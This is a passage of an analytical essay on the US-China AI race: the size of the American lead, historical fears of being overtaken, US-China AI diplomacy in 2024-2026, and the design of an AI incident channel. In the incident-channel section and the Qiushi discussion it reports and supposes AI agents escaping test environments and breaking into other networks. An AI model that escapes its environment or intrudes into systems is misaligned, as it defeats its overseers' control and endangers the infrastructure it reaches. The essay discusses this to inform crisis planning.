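A lead gives a country time to be cautious, but the country may prefer to use that time for something else. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing. If a country were using its lead to work on safety, the lead would normally shrink.

There are some signs that American institutions will accept delay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. Eighteen days is about a tenth of a six-month lead. But withdrawing a finished model doesn't stop its developer from training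 the next one, so the country may have given up very little of its lead.

The companies' incentives mostly discourage them from using the lead to slow down. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed the slowdown, and was preparing to go public. He thinks the concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. Even a sincere company can't use the American lead on its own, because its American competitors share it. If Anthropic waits six months, the United States may still be ahead of China, but Anthropic will probably be behind OpenAI.

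This is why the second step of Amodei's plan requires companies to coordinate, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government help. In November he published a follow-up. Its principles for legislation include a speed limit on AI improving itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A law would solve the problem between companies, but it would need the support of politicians who fear China more than AI. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided instead with President Trump, who posted repeatedly that week about the importance of winning.

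### How much of the lead can a government count on?

Amodei's limit also requires someone to know how long the lead is. The defensible estimates for late 2026 run from three to eight months, and Anthropic itself calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain". If Washington believes the lead is eight months and lets its companies slow down by that much, but the lead is really three months, they end up five months behind. A government that regards falling behind as the worst outcome will plan on three months or less, so uncertainty about the lead will keep it from using much of that time for safety work.

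A single figure can also measure the wrong thing. Bauschard points out that one country may have the best model while the other leads in robotics, manufacturing or everyday use. Military drones need minerals, factories and trained units as well as software, so a six-month American slowdown might matter little in a drone war but a great deal in cyberattacks. Washington would need to know which abilities it could safely delay, and it can't learn that from general rankings.

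### Could one country pause a line of research alone?

A government might try to slow only the most dangerous research. For example, if American models became good at finding weaknesses in the widely used ciphers that keep communications secret, Washington might ask its companies to pause this cryptography research.

The pause would stop American companies from producing findings that someone could steal or leak, but others could still discover the weaknesses. If a rival found them first, American defenders would know less than their attackers.

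If the companies carried on instead, a lead of about six months might give the United States that long to replace vulnerable systems, provided it kept the details secret and its rivals found no shortcut.

This reasoning counts against one country pausing alone, so it supports trying to stay ahead. But it also suggests that a lead in knowledge may not last, which makes a secure lead less likely. The reasoning applies less well to frontier models themselves, because training them is much harder to hide than looking for a flaw in a cipher, which people can do almost anywhere without a government being able to inspect them all. Two governments therefore have a better chance of limiting frontier training together.

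## How accurate have fears of being overtaken been?

A government that slows down, alone or by agreement, has to judge what its rival is doing out of sight. Historians can now check some earlier judgements of this kind. In the 1940s American officials feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was not building. In the late 1950s they feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. After 1972 they came to suspect a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which was real and bigger than they thought.

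### The German bomb

According to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), the fear of Hitler that drives Castle Bravissimo was strongest among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as able and well informed as his colleagues. He also wanted a faster American programme and was arguing for one.

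He was right about the physicists but wrong about what they would do. That same month Werner Heisenberg, who led the German project, told a military delegation that he doubted a bomb was feasible, and Germany dropped the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The Americans were speeding up their own work at the time. The Germans thought that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either, though they continued small-scale research on reactors.

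The British were the first to find out that Germany was not close to building a bomb. They had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. They could also follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were running a secret weapons project. Wellerstein dates their conclusion to the end of 1943, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1994) dates it to as early as that summer. Arjun Makhijani notes that an American status report in August 1943 still suggested that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on.

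General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on the British view. In January 1944 he wrote that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but that he could not disregard it until someone had explained away the reports of German raw materials. To illustrate with invented figures, if he had begun with a 20 per cent suspicion that Germany was building a bomb, and British agents had a 25 per cent chance of missing such a project, their failure to find one should have cut his suspicion to about 6 per cent. He might well have carried on even then if he thought a German bomb could lose the Allies the war. To persuade him to stop, the Allies needed a search that could not have missed a real project, and they could carry one out only by occupying Germany.

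The Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and intelligence officers, followed the advancing troops and seized papers, equipment and people. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from documents found at Strasbourg in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb. Years later he called this evidence "irrefutable", in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time he was less sure, according to Wellerstein, and Groves was not convinced until the spring of 1945.

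In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, as a reason for what the Manhattan Project had already spent. Work on the bomb never slowed, and the first test came two months after Germany surrendered.

By then the bomb had other purposes. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because he had joined only to deter Hitler. Wellerstein knows of no other scientist there who did the same. Rotblat later said that many colleagues with similar motives stayed to see whether their calculations were right, while some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan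 and others worried about their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no scruples about staying.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets had a dangerous and growing lead in ICBMs, which they called the missile gap. The table shows how official American views changed. National estimates are the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies.

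| Date | Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | National estimate | Up to 10 prototypes at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | National estimate | Capacity to have 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| November 1959 | Air Force intelligence chief | 50 by mid-1960, 250 by mid-1961, 800 by mid-1963 |
| Mid-1961 | National estimate | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
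| September 1961 | National estimate | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

The figures for 1957 and 1958 come from the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the Air Force forecast from an account on the history site Weapons and Warfare, and the last figure from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Historians usually put the number of operational Soviet launchers in 1961 at about four, so even the last figure was too high. The Air Force had expected 185 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year, more than forty times the historians' estimate.

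The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build if it tried, which is easy to mistake for what it would build. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this mistake by boasting of missiles he did not have. Compton had also inferred intention from ability.

President Eisenhower knew from U-2 spy plane photographs that Khrushchev was lying, but he kept the evidence secret and the public did not believe his reassurances. The next administration had pictures from the new Corona satellites. According to the volunteer-written Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, a firm believer in the gap, examined them in person in January 1961. The pictures showed no Soviet launchers, which were too big to miss. McNamara said publicly in February that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. Yet in early September the agencies'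 figures for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum later published by the State Department.

The people who gave the highest numbers often had something to gain. Weapons and Warfare accuses the armed services of using the scare to enlarge their budgets, and names the Air Force's intelligence chief, James Walsh, as the worst offender. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the agencies' dispute with the Air Force over the size and pace of the Soviet programme to the estimates of late 1959. The CIA also had a reputation to protect. In a draft in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), its officials conceded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but blamed the crisis itself on the impression made by Soviet successes in rocketry. But British analysts made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs with much the same raw intelligence, so American analysts'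 assumptions must have mattered too.

The correction came too late to prevent the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), habits that began in those years lasted throughout the nuclear arms race.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid weapons work behind ordinary medical research. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

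In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Stafford and colleagues note that this was one of several accidents in which pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the treaty.

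The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and did not resume making them when it later suspected cheating. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its leaders had come to see germs as poor weapons. In terms of the trust dilemma, the United States could tolerate being the only side to hold back, so even a justified fear did not start a race.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, wrote after emigrating that he and his colleagues had never believed that the United States had given up biological weapons. They were wrong, but their fear gave them a reason to break the treaty banning those weapons.

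### Why some beliefs were easier to correct

Missiles are easier to check for than biological weapons, because a missile launcher stands in the open and has one use, while a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Outsiders needed a defector to tell them what such a laboratory was really for. AI is closer to the laboratory, because nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is being used to train. Evidence also had to reach people who would accept it. Eisenhower's photographs did little to correct fears of a missile gap while he kept them secret, whereas a believer in the gap could look at the Corona satellite pictures for himself.

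These are famous cases rather than a fair sample, so they don't show that fears of being overtaken are usually exaggerated. Governments also make the opposite mistake. In 1949 CIA analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. The lesson is more that governments can take years to learn the truth. American officials took more than two years to accept that Germany was not building a bomb, about four years to drop the missile gap, and much longer to confirm the biological programme. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, the race could be over before a mistaken belief that lasts two years is corrected.

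### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Chinese developers are only about six months behind American ones, but their ability doesn't show what their government intends. Compton and the missile forecasters went wrong by mistaking ability for intention. The word "race" is also vague. In an article cited in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate AI races between the two countries. China could be competing hard in some of them without aiming for superintelligence.

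China's published plans mostly concern the use of AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies and gave no one a permanent lead. The state has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious national project would require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of the influential advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is imminent.

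*Against racing to AGI* concluded in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. In October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found that AI development still lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It also doubts that the US has been racing consistently, since the government has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China. These works are less independent than they look, because Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and *Triple Risk* relies on the same paper and on another of his essays.

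There is evidence on the other side:

- In 2017 China set itself the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all said that they want to build AGI.
- *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a one trillion yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.
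- Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, writes that both governments see AI leadership as central to economic, military and global power. She attributes the quietness of China's public debate to control, so the absence of open argument reveals little about what people there think.
- Critics described in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* say that Beijing has a long history of dissembling, including over arms control.

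The Soviet case shows that a public commitment can mean little, so China's published plans cannot rule out a secret programme. China's shortage of advanced chips is stronger evidence against one, because a crash programme big enough to matter would have to take many of them from companies that are visibly competing for customers. As of October 2026, Beijing was probably not running a national project to reach superintelligence first.

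It is harder to judge how long that will last, because China's approach may reflect a shortage of chips and money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that putting everything into compute makes little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If chips became plentiful, these laboratories might change their approach. A Chinese company could also build a dangerous model while competing for customers, even if Beijing never decided to race.

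### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the description alone might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to talk about AI that would encourage cooperation instead. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions.

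Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing in *The most dangerous fiction*, which *Triple Risk* quotes, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the story could still become true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of Cambridge essays that make a similar argument.

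The trust dilemma shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, each side holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. If both governments start out 70 per cent sure, but a lobbying campaign lowers Washington's confidence to 60 per cent, Washington will race. Beijing will see this and race too, which will make Washington's fear look correct. Historians would struggle to tell this case from one in which China had always meant to race.

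Transformer gives plenty of evidence that American companies use the fear of being overtaken to get what they want. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill failed, though its opponents also had other arguments. Transformer's main funder also gives money to work on catastrophic risks, so Transformer has an interest in this debate too. And a claim that helps a company raise money may still be true. The Soviet biological programme was real, and it would have been even if American laboratories had used it to ask for money.

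There is much less evidence that American talk changes Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. According to a paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, the race narrative puts speed ahead of safety and makes sharing information politically sensitive. Chinese institutions have an obvious interest in making this argument, because the US government uses the race to justify its chip controls. Those controls may also affect Beijing's choices more than anything American officials say.

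### Does belief in a race make people accept more risk?

Several polls from 2026 address closely related questions. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered American voters on 3–7 April. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that it might mean giving up the American lead. However, in a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 per cent said that it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

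Both polls measure what people want, but neither tests whether believing in a race changes it. To test that, a pollster would have to give a random half of respondents a reason to believe in the race and compare their answers with the rest. Even questions that ask people to weigh AI oversight against the trade-offs involved have been rare, according to the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns on AI safety. The report is based on an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June.

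GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, tested messages about an arms race with China in an experiment. It concluded that warnings about the dangers have to explain the policy trade-offs. The responses were collected years before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to opinion now.

A newer experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had 42 members of an online group estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning of a Chinese AI breakthrough. The scenario may have made people more hopeful about cooperation, which would count against the idea that frightening stories only feed a race. But with only about 21 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of 15 percentage points if individual estimates typically varied by 25. The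 experiment also measured what people expected governments to do, not how much danger they would accept themselves.

The best recent evidence on risk-taking is still the idealised race game in which participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Those participants could see their position on a screen, whereas governments have to guess theirs. War games with officials could test the effect of a wrong guess by telling some teams that a rival was racing and others that it was not, then asking each team what chance of disaster it would accept. No published game from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The best evidence of how officials behave when they are unsure is still cases like Groves's, who thought a German bomb unlikely but kept the American bomb project going.

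## How has the fear of falling behind shaped talks between the United States and China?

The United States and China first held official talks about the dangers of AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed on several things, none of which would slow either country's AI development. Over the same period, Washington tightened its chip controls and accused Chinese companies of theft, and people in both capitals dismissed calls for restraint as a trick to help the other side.

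### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

That November, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks for this. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and keeping it would not slow down any AI company. It also does not cover AI systems that might sort warnings or advise the person who decides. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and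 Strategy (CISS), thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries agree on red lines and detailed ways of assessing the risk, and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

Official talks on AI then stopped. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same centre, calls it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without such talks. At the rate of progress in Epoch AI's trend, the best models improved more in those two years than GPT-5 did over GPT-4.

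### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese announcement did not include an agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

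A strict rule against letting powerful models spread would hurt China's open-weight developers much more than the leading American companies, even though the aim sounds neutral. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had asked for something broader, a "race to the top" on safety.

The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, finds that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

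Asia Times reports that some state media and commentators in China saw Washington's invitation to AI talks as a sign of weakness, prompted by fear that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever happened, and thought this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Beijing called the charge groundless. Twelve days later Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed. He had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents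 that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

So the talks went ahead despite the accusations but did not settle them. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could discuss distillation and AI weapons once there was more trust.

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade talks. Diplomats and security officials held the 2024 talks. The new arrangement has a practical advantage, because Bessent and He meet regularly and their presidents listen to them. But it also ties AI safety to tariffs. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the AI dialogue could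 end if the truce collapses.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official wording, which is nearly identical. Both versions include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an incident channel, a fixed line for telling each other about dangerous AI events.

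The American and Chinese versions differ in two small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". The American version also says "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one says "AI", although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). If the two governments ever write rules, they will first have to agree on which systems the rules cover.

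Trump said at the same summit that he was still reluctant to add new guardrails.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November about the coming summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not offer to slow anything down. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two governments "are establishing" the incident channel, so it was not yet open seven weeks after they agreed on it.

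On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's remote use of advanced chips. The rule took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met.

Their meeting lasted about an hour. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua journalists Yang and Wang (2026) report in a longer Chinese-language article, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Both reports mention a plan of action for the relationship as a whole, but neither mentions an agreement on military AI.

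Bessent announced that agreement on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These are very different rules. Only the first would stop a drone from picking its own target or a missile-defence system from firing by itself. Eight days later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

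The evidence for a second result is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither Chinese account mentions them and nobody has published what they are. The article also says that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without discussing a definition.

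Neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue promised for November. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the two sides may count the presidents' conversation as the promised session. If so, they kept the promise, but an hour that also had to cover tariffs, Taiwan, Iran and farm exports left little time to discuss model testing.

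| Subject | Who has announced it | State on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Both governments, November 2024 | A declaration, with no procedure for checking it |
| AI dialogue | Both governments, September 2026 | One known session, in New York on 20 September |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September 2026 | No sign that it is open |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China, September 2026 | No signing announced |
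| Exchange of model-testing practices | Bessent, as something he expected | No exchange announced |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, after Shenzhen | No text |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports | Contents unknown |

The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

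### The same proposal, two opposite suspicions

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump described fears that AI could end humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. Chinese officials and state media called the same warnings fearmongering to help America win. The two sides cannot both be right about who would benefit, but either government could imagine keeping its side of a bargain while the other did not.

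Each government also sees the other as the obstacle to safety. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Chen told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees Washington's zero-sum thinking as the main problem. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes a paradox in which each country seeks security through a technological advantage and makes both less secure.

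This matters most for the chip controls, which Beijing takes as proof that Washington wants to keep it in second place. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the most advanced Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, because it wanted to build up its own suppliers. If China succeeds, permission to buy American chips will be worth less, and Washington will have less to offer in a future bargain.

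### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

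An essay does not commit the government to anything, and Beijing has a motive to talk about dangers that might persuade the country in the lead to slow down. Still, the Party controls what appears in Qiushi, so some senior people must at least have been willing to see the argument in print. The essay is a reason to doubt what many Americans assume, that Beijing thinks the danger negligible and would race even against a rival it trusted. On the public record of autumn 2026, the American president dismissed the danger more firmly than the Chinese president did.

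Actions would be better evidence that the fear is real. If Chinese regulators began holding back frontier models until developers could show that the models were controllable, even though this weakened China's position, outsiders would have good reason to believe it.

### What an incident channel needs

An accident with AI can look like an attack. Suppose an American company is testing a swarm of AI agents, like the one that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the agents escape into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese engineers would see a skilled intrusion from American servers. Xiao warns that governments could misread malfunctions this way, and the Center for International Security and Strategy has made the same point about cyber incidents generally. An early message from the US government might keep China from retaliating for an accident.

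Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that such a channel needs designated contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures.

The contacts have to be awake, able to understand a technical message, and allowed to reply. As of 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. The contacts also need to be told about an incident before they can report it. The company whose model has escaped will usually know first, and it may prefer to fix the problem quietly. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore points out that the plan leaves out the private sector. Unless companies have to tell their own government within hours, the contacts may not know there is anything to report.

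The list of incident types determines when one government has to call the other. A narrow list, such as one limited to AI agents getting into another country's power grid, would produce few calls but miss new kinds of incident, while a broad list would produce so many that the important ones would be hard to pick out. The fear of falling behind also gives each country a reason to keep the list short, because reporting that a model broke out of its test environment reveals to a rival how capable the model is and how weak its owner's controls are. Governments could begin with incidents that have already crossed a border, since the other side will probably find out about those anyway.

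Procedures cover what a message must contain and how quickly the other side must reply. A useful first message might name the model and its owner, list the systems it has reached and explain how to shut it out. The content matters because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that one serious intrusion in five is an accident, and that governments admit 90 per cent of accidents and pass off 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents. Then only 43 per cent of the messages that claim an accident are true. If the sender also had to supply records of what the AI was doing, and they were so hard to forge that governments passed off only 5 per cent of attacks as accidents, 82 per cent of those messages would be true.

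Using the channel could also build trust in a way that signing an agreement cannot. A government that secretly meant to race would still sign, because signing requires no sacrifice, so its signature would be weak evidence of its intentions. Reporting an accident is harder because it is embarrassing and gives away information. Suppose that a government that wants restraint would report a serious accident 80 per cent of the time, and one that means to race would do so 40 per cent of the time. If Washington starts out 60 per cent confident that Beijing wants restraint, one honest report should raise that to 75 per cent, above the two-thirds needed for restraint in the earlier trust dilemma.

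### Why earlier lines went unanswered

The two countries have had ways of reaching each other in a crisis for decades, but Beijing has often not responded. In 1999 American officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan, and the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. His ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

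The equipment was not to blame in any of these cases. Chinese officials below the top leadership have little freedom to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, which can take longer than the crisis allows. Beijing also treats contact as something to grant or withhold. In August 2022 it suspended several military channels to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and it agreed to restore them only in November 2023. Chinese strategists also object that crisis lines at sea make it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China, when Beijing would rather they stayed away.

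This last objection is weaker for AI, because either country's models could cause the accident and a warning protects whichever country they have broken into. Governments would be just as tempted to withhold contact as a protest, particularly through a channel that is part of the trade talks. Taking a long time to settle on an official position would do more harm, because AI agents can spread through a network in minutes.

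One remedy is to use the line when nothing is wrong. Washington and Moscow opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in 1988. Their staff exchanged routine notifications about missiles and inspections around the clock in fixed formats, so answering a message did not require a political decision. American and Chinese AI contacts could exchange regular test messages and reports of minor incidents. Xiao has proposed joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI accidents, which would show whether anyone replies before a real emergency occurs.

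### Which safety work can rivals share?

Many American officials worry that any cooperation on AI will help China catch up, but whether it would depends on the subject. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess whether working together in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give the other side an opening to do harm, for instance by spying. They conclude that research on verification (ways of checking whether a party keeps to an agreement) and shared protocols (such as common procedures for handling incidents) may be suitable areas for cooperation.

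Most of the proposals that Chinese and American officials and scholars made in 2026 fall within or close to those areas. The table applies the same three tests to these proposals and to two subjects that none of them covers.

| Subject | Who proposed it in 2026 | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and crisis procedures | Bessent, Xiao, Sun, Cai | Very little, if reports leave out how an attack worked |
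| Common terms and categories of risk | Xiao | Almost nothing |
| Procedures for testing models before release | Bessent, Xiao, Cai | Some insight into how to draw out a model's hidden abilities |
| Detecting deepfakes and tracing where content came from | Cai | Clues about how to avoid detection |
| The test questions for biological or cyber weapons | None of them | A guide to the hardest steps in making one |
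| Training methods that make models follow instructions | None of them | More useful models, including military ones |

Model testing needs the most care because some parts of a test are riskier to share than others. Two governments can safely compare how long they test a model, who does it, and what result should stop a release. They would be unwise to swap the questions in a bioweapons test. They could instead each run their own test on the same model and compare only whether it passed.

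Even this exchange would be lopsided. American testers can download many leading Chinese models, but Chinese testers cannot download the best American ones. Cai says China would not accept joining risk assessments that the United States had defined on its own, and Chinese officials might see this exchange that way. A fairer version would give Chinese testers supervised access to an American model, but American companies would see a risk of distillation.

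Training methods are the hardest to share, although they may do the most for safety. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as research on making AI do what people want, and it became one of the main ways companies turned raw models into products. A country that shared its best alignment methods might improve its rival's exports and weapons. It would also make an accident in the rival's laboratory less likely, which matters a lot if such an accident could harm everyone.

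The leader can't be sure of that benefit either. If China were delaying an AI system only because its developers could not control it, American help might lead them to release it sooner, as the laggard does in Stafford and colleagues' model. The help would have to remove most of the danger to be clearly worth giving.

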